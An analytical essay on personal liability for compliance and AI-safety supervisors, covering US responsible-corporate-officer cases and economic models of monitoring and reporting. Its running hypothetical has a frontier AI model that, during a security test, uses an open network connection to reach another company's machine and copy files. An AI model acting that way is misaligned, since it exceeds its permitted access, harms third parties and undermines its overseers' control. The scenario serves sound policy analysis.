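# Personal liability for managers who oversee compliance and AI safety, and its effect on reporting

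## What it means to hold a supervisor personally liable

Personal liability for supervisors is a legal rule that holds a manager, as well as the employer, responsible for violations other people commit. A *supervisor* here is anyone whose job includes making sure others follow the rules, such as a line manager, compliance officer, security chief or head of safety. *Personal liability* means a fine, a ban, an award of damages or a prison sentence imposed on that individual. Supporters of such rules expect managers who face these penalties to look harder for problems. Sceptics expect them to flood the authorities with trivial reports, keep quiet, or merely produce paperwork. No researcher has yet studied an AI developer under such a rule, so most of the evidence comes from banks, company accounts and workplace accidents.

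Suppose a safety team lead at a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, approves a test environment. The environment is an isolated set of computers on which a model will attempt security tasks, and the model is permitted to access only those computers. Somebody has left one network connection open. During a run, the model finds the connection, reaches a machine that belongs to another company and copies files. The logs contain evidence of this, but more than three weeks pass before an engineer reads them and writes to the lead.

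The lead is the supervisor, and the violation is the company's failure to keep the model within its permitted scope, which we assume is illegal. The engineer's message is an internal report, and anything the company then sends to a regulator is a report to an authority. The lead has a say in whether the company reports to the regulator, and she is also the person the authority might punish for what happened in the weeks between the two reports.

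Her *monitoring effort* is the time, money and skill she puts into finding violations. It includes whether she assigned anyone to read the logs and whether that person could recognise an intrusion in them. The *detection probability* is the chance that somebody finds a given violation. This chance can be very different for the lead than for an outsider, such as the company whose files the model copied.

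### Four standards of fault

Under *strict liability*, the lead is liable for the incident no matter how careful she was. The familiar legal example is an employer's liability for its employees. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains that an employer is absolutely liable for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, however well it supervised them.

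The *diligence standard* makes the lead liable for a violation that reasonable care would have detected, even if she did not know about it. The United Kingdom's senior managers regime for finance works this way, penalising senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Leaving logs unread for more than three weeks would probably make the lead liable under this standard, unless she could show that a competent team might well have left them as long.

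A law that requires knowledge or recklessness makes a supervisor liable only if she knew of the incident, or saw a serious risk of one and carried on. American food law requires at least this much for one category of violation. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Park* (1975), an ordinary first violation carried up to one year in prison, and a violation "with the intent to defraud or mislead" carried up to three.

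Bad faith is the hardest fault to prove. It would require showing that the lead consciously abandoned her duty, for instance by ordering her team not to look at the logs. An honest but poor decision to leave the logs until next month would not count, even if she knew the risk. Delaware company law requires this kind of bad faith to hold directors liable for failures of oversight.

Whether a supervisor's diligence was "reasonable" is hard to judge fairly after an incident, because a judge reading the logs already knows which of many thousands of lines mattered. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once one knows that it happened, can turn a diligence standard into something close to strict liability without any change in the text of the law.

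### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American courts have argued for eighty years over where federal food and drug law falls between those two standards. Lawyers call the law's rule for managers the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and it began with a case involving a small drug wholesaler in Buffalo.

The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them across state lines under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it read the statute as applying only to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people,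 and that penalties on companies alone would amount to a "license fee" for illegal business. He wrote that Congress had placed the hardship on people who could at least inform themselves, rather than on the public, who could not. The prosecution therefore did not need to prove that the defendant knew of any wrongdoing, and the burden could fall on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Frankfurter declined to define who stands in such a relation and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

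The next defendant to reach the Court, John Park, ran a far larger company, Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent twelve days in the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse pellets along the walls and a gnawed hole in a bale of lime Jello. When they returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner but still held contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". When the FDA wrote again about Baltimore, he said, he had consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the divisional head was already dealing with the problem. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury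 convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

An appeals court again reversed, this time because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for any "wrongful action" by Park himself. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the verdict. They held that a manager with authority over the matter has a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place that prevent them. The prosecution makes its basic case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A title alone is not enough. The size of the company did not excuse Park either. Chief Justice Burger observed that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that a president could not keep 16 warehouses clean. The 1970 letter was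 particularly damaging because, after it, Park could hardly claim to trust a system of delegation that had already failed once under largely the same staff.

Justice Stewart agreed with the majority's test, which he called "the language of negligence," but dissented because the trial judge had never given it to the jury. The judge had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

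One defense largely determines whether the doctrine is a diligence standard or, in effect, strict liability. The majority in *Park* wrote that the statute does not require what is "objectively impossible", so a manager may argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he presents evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to do so.

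Judges have been slow to accept the excuse that a subordinate failed to do the work. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Starr* (1976), ploughing in a nearby field drove mice into a food warehouse. The janitor ignored an order to clean up and may have been sabotaging the company. Dean Starr, the officer in charge, did not check on him for nearly a month. The court upheld Starr's conviction because an officer's duty of foresight includes having to "anticipate and counteract the shortcomings of delegees".

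The same court decided *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976) on the same day. Birds were eating rice in a warehouse on Maui. The company had known about them since August 1971 and had tried several devices. It said that it was waiting for materials for a wire cage when the inspectors came the following May. The judges answered that a wire cage was hardly a novel idea and that anyone with the required foresight would have tried one long before. The prosecutors also argued that an officer is not powerless if he could have prevented the violation by suspending the warehouse's operations. The judges left that point open. It matters for the safety lead because, on the prosecutors' view, she was never powerless if she has the authority to halt all testing, however deceptive the model and however careful her team.

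In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co* (1980), the federal district court in Massachusetts took a more lenient view. Chief Judge Caffrey found two possible meanings of the powerlessness defence in the *Park* opinion. It might apply only when the officer's post gave him no authority over the problem, in which case it merely rebuts the prosecution's own evidence. Or it might cover an officer who exercised "extraordinary care" and still could not prevent the violation. Caffrey chose the second reading, partly because a second conviction carries severe penalties. He reversed the convictions of three officers and sent their cases back for new findings. The magistrate had convicted one of them, the president, simply for being president; Caffrey conceded that the line between that and a "responsible relationship" was arguably no wider than a corporate bylaw. If his reading is right,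 the doctrine is a very demanding standard of diligence, but other courts need not follow a single trial judge.

Individual fines in these cases ran from $50 to $500 a count, so the exact standard of fault could seem unimportant. It mattered more when a 2010 salmonella outbreak led to prison sentences for two executives. The outbreak affected as many as 56,000 people, according to the National Law Review's *Father and Son Food Company Executives Sentenced to Prison for Salmonella Outbreak*. Jack DeCoster owned the egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Both pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one and held that the prosecution did not have to prove knowledge. It also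 accepted the trial judge's finding that the two men had not followed all of their experts' recommendations.

The three appeal judges disagreed about fault. Judge Gruender, whose vote was needed for the majority, added that *Park* requires a finding of negligence, while Judge Beam saw no proof of either a guilty mind or negligence, according to Legal Newsline's *Salmonella case brings corporate culpability into focus*. The full court declined to rehear the case that September. By then, the FDA's procedures manual no longer required that an executive have known of a violation and taken part in it before the agency would seek a prosecution, according to the law firm Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

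### Why the company's liability may not suffice

When Acme is fined, its shareholders bear the cost. The company can at most dismiss the manager at fault and sue him for what he owns. The economists Polinsky and Shavell, whose argument Kraakman reviewed, concluded that when the possible harm is very large, these private sanctions may be too weak to make employees take enough care, and the state may also need to fine or imprison them. This concern applies to AI because a model could do far more damage on other people's machines than a safety lead's savings could cover.

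The company also has less control over a manager because penalties come years after the violation, when the manager may have left. Kraakman also cited work by Arlen and Carney on managers of firms close to bankruptcy, who release false information to save their jobs and have little reason to fear what a court may later do to the firm. If the firm survives to pay damages to defrauded investors, the money comes from other investors who were just as innocent.

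Chapman, another author in Kraakman's review, held, however, that moving liability from individuals to the enterprise protects firms from overcompliance, since a manager who fears for himself will spend the company's money on safety well beyond what is worth the cost. Polinsky and Shavell's proposal partly addresses this concern by making the company strictly liable for the harm and its employees liable only for negligence. A diligence standard for the supervisor fits that design better than strict liability does.

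### Indemnity and insurance

A company can also promise to repay a manager for damages, fines or legal fees, which is called an *indemnity*. Or an insurer can pay these costs under a liability policy for managers. According to Kraakman, well-capitalised firms invariably shield their managers in one of these ways, so personal liability for ordinary wrongs mostly protects victims of firms too poor to pay.

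The effect on incentives is simple to write down. Let *L* be the award against the supervisor, *p* the chance that she has to face it, and *c* the share that the company or an insurer covers. Her expected loss is

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the award would be $400,000 and the chance of it is 5%. Her expected loss is $20,000 if nobody covers her, and $2,000 if the company covers nine tenths. Suppose also that having the logs read properly would remove the risk but take effort she values at $5,000. She would be better off having them read if she had no indemnity, but with one the effort outweighs her expected loss, so the threat of liability no longer gives her enough reason to do it.

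Polinsky and Shavell expected firms to raise the wages of employees who face criminal liability, to compensate them for the risk. Higher pay leaves the lead's reason to take care intact because she keeps the money whether or not an incident occurs, whereas an indemnity pays out only once she is liable.

Some laws forbid companies to indemnify managers for their own misconduct, and insurance cannot spare a manager a prison term or a ban. Park's fines totaled $250, so if his case frightened other company presidents, it must have been because of the criminal record. Readers of a study of personal liability need to know who ultimately paid, because a finding of "no effect" may come from a regime under which managers lost no money of their own.

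### What the evidence has to answer

Personal liability may not lead a supervisor to monitor more carefully if the company's insurer covers what she owes. It may also have no effect if she would be liable whatever she did, because extra care would not reduce her risk.

Personal liability could affect how truthful reports are by pushing supervisors towards either under-reporting or over-reporting. *Under-reporting* means withholding violations, or signs of them, that the rules require a supervisor to report. *Over-reporting* means reporting cases so weakly suspicious that the reports as a whole become less useful. The lead who reports the copied files also gives the authority evidence that she left her logs unread, which is a reason to keep quiet. If the law punishes her only for failing to report, she will report every odd line in the logs. Lawmakers can ease this dilemma with a *safe harbour*,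 a rule that spares or reduces punishment for those who report promptly or follow a set procedure. Companies already have something similar in the American federal sentencing guidelines of 1991. *Corporate Compliance Programs* (Gruenstein, 2019) described how, under these guidelines, a company with an effective compliance programme that reports itself, cooperates and accepts responsibility can in some circumstances cut its maximum fine by as much as 90%.

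Some of the added monitoring may be *performative*, meaning that a supervisor chooses it for the record it leaves and not for the violations it finds. Credit for a compliance programme gives people a reason to build one that looks good on paper, and Gruenstein noted that the US Department of Justice has repeatedly refused credit for a "paper program". Enron had a code of conduct, but its board waived the rules on conflicts of interest three times so that the chief financial officer could hold stakes in entities that did business with the company. The safety lead could pay a skilled engineer to read the logs, or she could have a junior colleague sign a weekly form saying that someone has reviewed them. The form costs less and might protect her just as well in court. A researcher who counts records of review would see more monitoring in both cases. To tell them apart, he needs to know how many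 violations there were to find, and he is unlikely to know that when violations are technical and well hidden.

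## Models of how liability changes monitoring

Economists have modeled how a supervisor would respond to liability if she only weighed the burden of monitoring against the punishment she expected. They reach conflicting conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what each party can observe.

In the simplest case, the court knows exactly how careful the safety lead was and how careful she should have been. Suppose she decides how many days, *x*, her team may leave the logs unread. Waiting saves effort that she values at 4,000*x* − 100*x*² dollars a year, and it exposes other people to expected harm of 100*x*² dollars a year. These figures are invented, but the set-up follows *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). If she considered only her own effort, she would wait twenty days. When the harm to others is included, the best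 delay is ten days, because after that another day adds more harm than it saves in effort.

If the law sets the diligence standard at ten days and makes her pay for all the harm when she waits longer, she will wait exactly ten days and pay nothing. Compared with reading the logs at once, she gains $27,900 by waiting nine days and $30,000 by waiting ten. If she waits eleven, she owes $12,100 for the harm, which leaves her with a gain of $19,800. A fixed fine for waiting longer than ten days would also work if it exceeded the $10,000 she could gain by waiting twenty days instead of ten, and raising it further would not change her choice.

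### When monitoring exposes the firm

That calculation leaves out the fact that reading the logs creates a record of what was in them, which the authority may later find. Arlen (1994) modelled this effect in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Angelucci and Han (2010), in *Monitoring Managers Through Corporate Compliance Programs*, summarise her concern that a firm may monitor too little or keep its evidence to itself because better internal monitoring exposes it to heavy sanctions.

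Suppose a developer's models break out of their test environments ten times a year when nobody reads the logs. Outsiders notice one of the ten, and the developer pays $1 million for it under strict liability. If the developer has the logs read, its engineers become more careful and the number of break-outs falls to five. But the authority now learns of three of them, through documents or staff who talk, so the developer pays $3 million, three times as much as before, even though the harm has halved. Raising the sanction to $10 million per break-out only widens the gap between what the developer pays with and without monitoring, from $2 million to $20 million.

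Under strict liability, monitoring reduces a firm's expected liability only if violations fall by a larger factor than the authority's detection probability rises. In this example, violations halved while the detection probability rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%. This result assumes that what the firm finds tends to reach the authority. If the authority would have learned of every break-out anyway, halving the number would have halved the expected liability.

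In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguished two kinds of effort that the simple case treats as one. Preventive measures make a violation harder or less rewarding without changing the authority's chance of discovering it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. A setting that closes every network connection by default is a preventive measure, and strict liability gives the developer a good reason to install it. Reading logs is largely policing, so strict liability may discourage it.

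The proposed remedy was a "composite" regime, with high penalties that fall sharply for a firm that has carried out its duties to monitor, investigate and report. Suppose each break-out does $600,000 of harm and having the logs read costs $500,000 a year. A developer that did not monitor pays $4 million for each detected break-out, and one that did pays $1 million. Without monitoring, a developer expects one detection a year and so $4 million in penalties. With monitoring, it expects three detections, and its total cost is $3.5 million, including the $500,000 for reading the logs. Monitoring therefore saves it $500,000 a year.

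Arlen and Kraakman intended even the diligent developer to pay a penalty. They set this remaining penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection, here $600,000 divided by 0.6, or $1 million. If a firm that did its duty paid nothing, it would ignore the harm that even careful testing causes and would run too many tests. Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither the American sentencing guidelines nor the privileges for environmental audits, which at least 18 states had adopted by the end of 1996, gave firms the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

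Both models concern the liability of firms. Arlen and Kraakman left the incentives of individual managers to a later paper, though they regarded firm liability and individual liability as partial substitutes. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, explained that lawmakers turn to managers, even those who commit no crime themselves, because their leverage over employees makes them prime targets for legal incentives.

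When the manager is the one who pays, the residual penalty loses much of its purpose, because she does not collect the profits from extra tests and may not decide how many to run. She may also be unable to pay it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever discovered. At that rate, the formula sets the penalty at three times the harm.

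Arlen's effect may also be stronger for an individual, because a log review can expose the lead's own delay and she may be the person who decides whether anyone reviews the logs. Strict liability gives her no credit for the review, whereas a diligence standard lets her use it in her defence. Under that standard, the review makes a case against her more likely but also improves her chance of winning it. She then decides separately whether to pass on what she finds, a decision the economist Előd Takáts modelled for banks.

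### When nobody knows where the court will draw the line

The composite regime and the diligence standard both need a court that can recognise proper monitoring. Calfee and Craswell found that a supervisor who cannot predict where the court will set the standard has reasons both to monitor more and to monitor less, and they worked out the net effect.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a court finds the lead liable if she leaves the logs for *x* days, and let *L*(*x*) be the expected harm, which she must pay in full if she loses. Write *x*\* for the best delay, ten days in the example. A prime marks the amount by which a quantity rises with one more day of delay. At *x*\*, her gain from waiting slightly longer is

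[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*).

The first term gives the supervisor a reason to take too little care, because another day of delay adds to the harm but she may win her case and pay for none of it. The second term gives her a reason to take too much care, because another day also raises the chance that she must pay for all the harm, including the part that would have happened even with perfect care. She reads the logs sooner than she should if the total is negative, and later than she should if it is positive.

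In the example, a ten-day delay causes $10,000 of harm, and an eleventh day adds about $2,000. Suppose the court is right on average but may draw the line up to two days before or after the correct point. At ten days the lead has an even chance of losing, and each further day raises that chance by 25 percentage points. The formula gives $1,000 − $2,500, so she becomes too careful. If the court might instead draw the line anywhere between zero and twenty days, her chance of losing at ten days is still even, but another day raises it by only 5 points. The formula then gives $1,000 − $500, so she becomes too lax.

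Managers who are moderately uncertain how a court will judge their diligence take too much care, while those who are very uncertain take too little, because a little more diligence hardly protects them when the court's judgement is close to random. Courts probably make larger errors about technical violations, because a judge who cannot read the logs has little idea what a competent team would have noticed in them.

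They are also harder for outsiders to discover. Calfee and Craswell observed that the chance of liability can include the chance that anybody brings a case. The table shows the lead's best choice when every incident comes to light and when only half do. The last row adds hindsight bias by assuming that the court sets the line anywhere between zero and ten days, always at or below the proper delay.

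| Where the court may draw the line | Delay she chooses if every incident comes to light | Delay she chooses if half do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 days | 10.0 days | 10.0 days |
| 8 to 12 days | 8.8 days | 10.3 days |
| 0 to 20 days | 11.0 days | 13.3 days |
| 0 to 10 days (hindsight) | 8.7 days | 13.3 days |

A low detection probability does great damage when the standard is vague, but none when it is certain, because half the penalty is then still enough to keep the lead at ten days. Under a vague standard, hindsight bias makes her more careful if every incident comes to light, but not if half stay hidden. If half stay hidden, she does best to wait so long that any court would hold her liable and to count on nobody finding out, so she in effect faces strict liability for half the harm.

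The size of these effects depends on the invented figures, and their direction depends on the penalty. If the lead had to pay only for the harm beyond what a careful supervisor would have caused, the second term of the formula would disappear and uncertainty could only make her too lax. Calfee and Craswell showed that the usual advice, to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment, is right under that narrower rule. Under full damages, it makes the penalty too large, and if uncertainty has already made people too careful, the right correction is to reduce the penalty.

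Personal penalties often do not grow with the harm. Park, the supermarket president, paid the same small fine on every count, and a ban from the industry is the same whatever the damage. Calfee and Craswell's formula for a fixed penalty is *L*′(*x*\*) divided by *F*′(*x*\*), the extra harm from slightly less care divided by the extra chance of punishment. When the court might draw the line anywhere between zero and twenty days, the penalty is $2,000 divided by 0.05, or $40,000. If only half of incidents are discovered, it doubles to $80,000. A legislature that sets one fine for all violations will therefore tend to set it too low for the technical ones.

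Another possible remedy is to change the standard of care. Calfee and Craswell found that a tougher standard usually makes people more careful, though care rises by less than the standard does. Under full damages, however, a tougher standard can make people less careful if the standards a court might apply fall within a narrow range and people already fall short of them. They then expect to be held liable anyway, so they gain less from a small improvement in care.

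Their model also assumes that people treat a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. Few supervisors would see the risk of prison that way, and fear would probably make them more careful than the table shows. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argued that greater legal uncertainty also hurts people directly, because it raises the risk of a regulator's disapproval and a small adjustment in effort does little to relieve it. They expected large, well-advised companies to accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. Safety leads may well feel the same way.

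### Judging a supervisor by what she catches

An authority that cannot judge effort may count results instead. A company's headquarters might reward a division head for the violations she uncovers, or threaten her if she uncovers suspiciously few. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) showed in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that such a count may be a poor measure of effort.

Their model has a population of potential offenders, a monitor who watches them, and an authority that sees only the number of detections. The monitor chooses *p*, the chance that she catches any given offence. Offenders know *p* roughly and face a fine *T* if she catches them. In the simplest version, the share of people who offend is *F* = 1 − *pT*, where *F* now stands for offences and no longer for the chance of liability. The number of detections is *p* × *F*. With *T* = 1 the figures are:

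| Monitoring *p* | Offences 1 − *p* | Detections *p*(1 − *p*) | Cost to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04*c* |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25*c* |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64*c* |

The last column uses the paper's assumption that the burden of monitoring is *c* × *p*², where *c* measures how onerous the monitor finds it. A lax monitor who catches a fifth of many offenders and a strict one who catches four fifths of a few both report 0.16 detections. In the paper's title, the scapegoats are the few people the lax monitor catches, and the black sheep are those the strict monitor catches.

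Suppose the authority wants *p* = 0.8 and promises a large bonus for exactly 0.16 detections. Setting *p* = 0.2 also produces 0.16 detections and takes a sixteenth of the effort, so the monitor chooses that instead. A threat to punish her for any other number fails for the same reason. The authority can induce at most *p* = 0.5, where detections peak and half the population still offends. Even an unlimited bonus would not help, because the monitor could still earn it with the laxer monitoring.

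Doubling the fine to *T* = 2 leaves offences unchanged, because weaker monitoring exactly offsets the heavier fine. Fewer people offend at any given level of monitoring, but detections now peak at *p* = 0.25, so the authority cannot induce more monitoring than that. At that level, offences are 1 − 0.25 × 2, which is again one half. Buechel and Muehlheusser argued that for other distributions of the gains from offending, the loss of monitoring can outweigh the heavier fine, so that deterrence falls.

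Suppose the monitor cares about her pay and effort, as before, but also dislikes offences and suffers a loss of *β* × *F* from them. Moving from *p* = 0.2 to *p* = 0.8 raises her loss from effort by 0.6*c* and lowers her loss from offences by 0.6*β*. If *β* is larger than *c*, she prefers the stricter of any two policies that produce the same number of detections, so the authority can induce only values of *p* of 0.5 or more. This helps when offences cause serious harm, but she will also police trivial offences more strictly than anybody wants.

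Motivation also changes how a monitor responds to payment for each detection. With a payment of *r* for each one, she chooses

*p* = (*r* + *β*) / (2(*r* + *c*)),

as long as this lies between zero and one. Set *c* = 1 and compare a weakly motivated monitor, with *β* = 0.5, with a strongly motivated one, with *β* = 1.5. Without any payment they choose 0.25 and 0.75. A bounty of 1 raises the weakly motivated monitor's effort to about 0.38, but it lowers the other's to about 0.63, because the easiest way for her to catch more offenders is to deter fewer of them.

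Liability for violations that the monitor herself uncovers works like a negative bounty, which is how Buechel and Muehlheusser interpret Arlen's model of corporate liability. A charge of 0.25 per detection lowers the weakly motivated monitor's effort from 0.25 to about 0.17. It raises the strongly motivated monitor's effort from 0.75 to about 0.83, because she avoids the charge by preventing offences. At a charge of 0.5, the weakly motivated monitor stops looking and the strongly motivated one catches every offence. The same law can therefore lead one safety lead to stop monitoring and another to monitor more, so an average over many firms could show no effect.

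These results assume, among other things, that the authority sees only the violations that are detected. Buechel and Muehlheusser recommended using independent measures where possible, citing German states that introduced common tests so that they need not rely on the marks schools award. An auditor could do something similar at a frontier developer by planting a hundred harmless violations and counting how many the lead's team finds, which would measure *p* directly.

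The other assumption is that offenders respond to the risk of being caught. If most of them would offend regardless of monitoring, detections would keep rising with the monitor's effort, and paying for detections could induce any level of monitoring. Engineers who leave network connections open can presumably be deterred. A model that attempts to leave its test environment may not respond to the risk of detection in the same way. If it does not, a count of its detected attempts is a better guide to monitoring effort than a count of engineers' lapses.

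### When the employer profits from the violation

Angelucci and Han's 2010 draft drops the earlier models' assumption that whoever does the monitoring doesn't want violations. A manager can break the law in a way that benefits him and, on average, the company. The owner chooses how to pay him and whether to adopt a compliance programme, modelled as a technology that may produce proof of a violation. She can use that proof to punish him, or to confirm that he committed the profitable violation and reward him for it.

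In this model, the manager commits the offense and the owner monitors him, so the sanction punishes the manager for his own conduct rather than for poor supervision. The model is relevant here because a supervisor who knowingly lets a profitable violation continue is in much the same position as this manager.

An example shows why the sanction on the manager matters. Suppose the manager gains 100 from a violation and the owner, without a compliance programme, can judge him only by profits. Profits are high three times in four if he breaks the law and once in four if he does not. Because profits are unreliable evidence, in the model the owner must pay 1.5 times the amount needed to dissuade him. A compliance programme would find proof of a violation 60% of the time.

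In the first case, the manager's fine is 80 and the authority audits a quarter of companies, so he expects to pay 20. The violation is then worth a net 80 to him, and the owner must spend 1.5 times that, or 120, to keep him honest. A dishonest owner need spend nothing to arrange the violation. With a programme whose findings the owner reports, the manager's expected fine rises to 56 and his net gain falls to 44. The better evidence also lowers the multiple from 1.5 to about 1.15, so keeping him honest costs about 51. The programme therefore helps, because it reduces what the owner must spend to keep the manager honest without making the violation cheaper to arrange.

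In the next case, the fine is 200 and the authority audits 90% of companies. The manager expects to pay 180, so he stays honest unless somebody pays him to break the law. A dishonest owner would have to spend 120 to persuade him. With a programme, his expected fine rises slightly, to 192, but she can now make payment conditional on proof that he broke the law. This removes the mark-up, so persuading him costs only 92. The programme makes the violation cheaper for a dishonest owner and doesn't help an honest one, whose manager would have stayed honest anyway.

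According to the draft's abstract, compliance programmes help "if and only if the managerial sanction is low". The proposition in the text is weaker. Programmes always help if the sanction on the manager is below his gain, but if it is above his gain, their effect depends on the fine for the company. With a low corporate fine, the authority has to audit often, and programmes do harm. With a medium fine, they make no difference. With a high fine, the authority can audit so rarely that the manager is tempted despite the larger sanction, and programmes help.

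Angelucci and Han concluded that a company should get no discount merely for having a programme, since that does not show how the owner uses it. They would give a partial discount to a company that reports what its programme finds, and none to the manager it reports. The American guidelines discussed earlier do count an effective programme in the company's favour.

The result depends on the company sharing in the violation's profits. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, a later version of the project, Angelucci and Han (2015) assumed instead that the employee's act harms the employer, as when he skips a tedious safety procedure and makes an accident more likely. Some employers still tolerate the act because preventing it costs too much, but none would pay an employee to commit it. Monitoring and a severe sanction on the employee then reinforce each other, because an employer who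 finds and reports the violation makes that sanction more likely. In this model, the authority should reduce the employer's penalty for such a report and punish the employee in full. An employee who reports himself should go unpunished, at least if he is indifferent to risk.

Admati and colleagues also studied violations that profit the company, but reached more pessimistic conclusions. They showed that a company can offset some or all of a manager's fine by giving him a larger stake in its shares, so that he gains more from the violation. Indemnity or insurance can also offset the fine. The earlier point that higher pay leaves a supervisor's incentives intact therefore holds for a fixed salary, but not for shares whose value rises when she cuts corners. Admati and colleagues also found that discounts for compliance programmes and self-reporting can increase total harm, because a company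 that expects a discount finds misconduct more profitable and may do more of it before anybody stops it.

Their model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, and they did not try to derive the best policy. It is unclear whether a frontier developer fits that assumption. An AI model that copies files from another company's machine brings its developer trouble and no profit, which resembles the 2015 version. But the hurried testing that left the connection open may have brought a release forward by weeks, and the developer and any safety lead who holds its shares could gain a great deal from that.

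## Models of when a liable supervisor reports or stays silent

Once somebody has read the logs, the safety lead must decide which findings to report to a regulator. Most odd log entries have an innocent explanation, so she is rarely certain that one is a violation. The following illustration, which uses invented figures and does not come from any published model, shows how liability affects her choice.

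### The reporting threshold

Suppose the lead thinks that a case is a violation with probability *s*. If she keeps quiet about a real violation, outsiders will later find it with probability *d*, and she will then pay a penalty *L*. Reporting costs her *r*, which covers the time to write the report, the interruption to testing and the annoyance of her colleagues. She reports if

*s* × *d* × *L* > *r*,

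which means that *s* must exceed the threshold *s*\* = *r* / (*d* × *L*).

If *r* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, a penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 20%, so she reports any case she thinks is more than 20% likely to be a violation. A penalty of 100 lowers the threshold to 2%, so more violations reach the regulator, along with many more false alarms. But if outsiders would find only 1% of unreported violations, a penalty of 100 gives a threshold of 100%, and she never reports, even when she is certain. Returning the threshold to 20% would require a penalty of 500, fifty times the penalty needed when outsiders would find half.

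The supervisor's decision to report depends on how likely she thinks discovery is. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) cite criminology research showing that the risk people perceive often differs substantially from the true risk. A regulator that quietly becomes better at finding violations may therefore receive no more reports than before.

Technical violations are hard for the lead to recognise as well as for outsiders to find. Suppose her logs contain 1,000 anomalies a year, of which about 30 are violations. A skilled team can pick out 30 anomalies that are each 90% likely to be violations and see that the rest are almost certainly harmless. The lead then reports those 30, whether her threshold for reporting is a 2% or a 20% chance of a violation. A team that cannot tell the anomalies apart can only give each a 3% chance of being a violation, so she reports all 1,000 if her threshold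 is 2% and none if it is 20%.

A small change in the detection probability can have the same effect. If the penalty is 100 and *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%, and the lead with the unskilled team goes from reporting everything to reporting nothing. So the same technical difficulty can cause over-reporting or under-reporting, depending on whether the typical ambiguous case lies above or below her threshold. Heavy penalties, alert outsiders and easy reporting make her more likely to over-report.

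### When the report exposes the supervisor

So far the lead has had nothing to hide. In the incident with the copied files, however, her report would also reveal that the logs lay unread for more than three weeks. Suppose the regulator punishes that lapse with a penalty *K* whenever a case she reports turns out to be a violation. Let *L* still stand for everything she pays if outsiders find the violation first. She now reports if

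*s* × (*d* × *L* − *K*) > *r*.

The table gives her threshold when *r* is 1 and *L* is 100.

| Penalty *K* for the lapse she reveals | Threshold if outsiders find half | Threshold if outsiders find a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 30 | 5% | never reports |
| 45 | 20% | never reports |
| 50 | never reports | never reports |

Once *K* reaches *d* × *L*, the lead stays silent however sure she is. *K* discourages her from reporting violations she has already found, whereas Arlen's perverse effect discouraged a firm from looking for them.

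A single supervisor can both over-report and under-report. When a case reflects badly on nobody, or only on another team, *K* is zero and she passes on anything with more than a 2% chance of being a violation. When a case exposes her own neglect, she may say nothing even if she is certain it is a violation. A regulator could receive hundreds of reports from her and still not hear about the worst incident, so the number of reports is not a reliable sign of candour.

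### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Over-reporting is a problem because someone has to read the reports. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks, which must tell the authorities about customers they suspect of laundering money. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf really appeared.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. If it pays to monitor the transfer, it receives a signal that is usually right but never certain, and then decides whether to report. The government sees whether the bank reports but not the signal, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank's staff know. It then decides how often to investigate reported and unreported transfers. If it proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never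 fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. Nobody can reconstruct the signal later, so the fine cannot depend on whether the bank's silence was reasonable. The bank is therefore strictly liable for each unreported case of laundering that the government proves.

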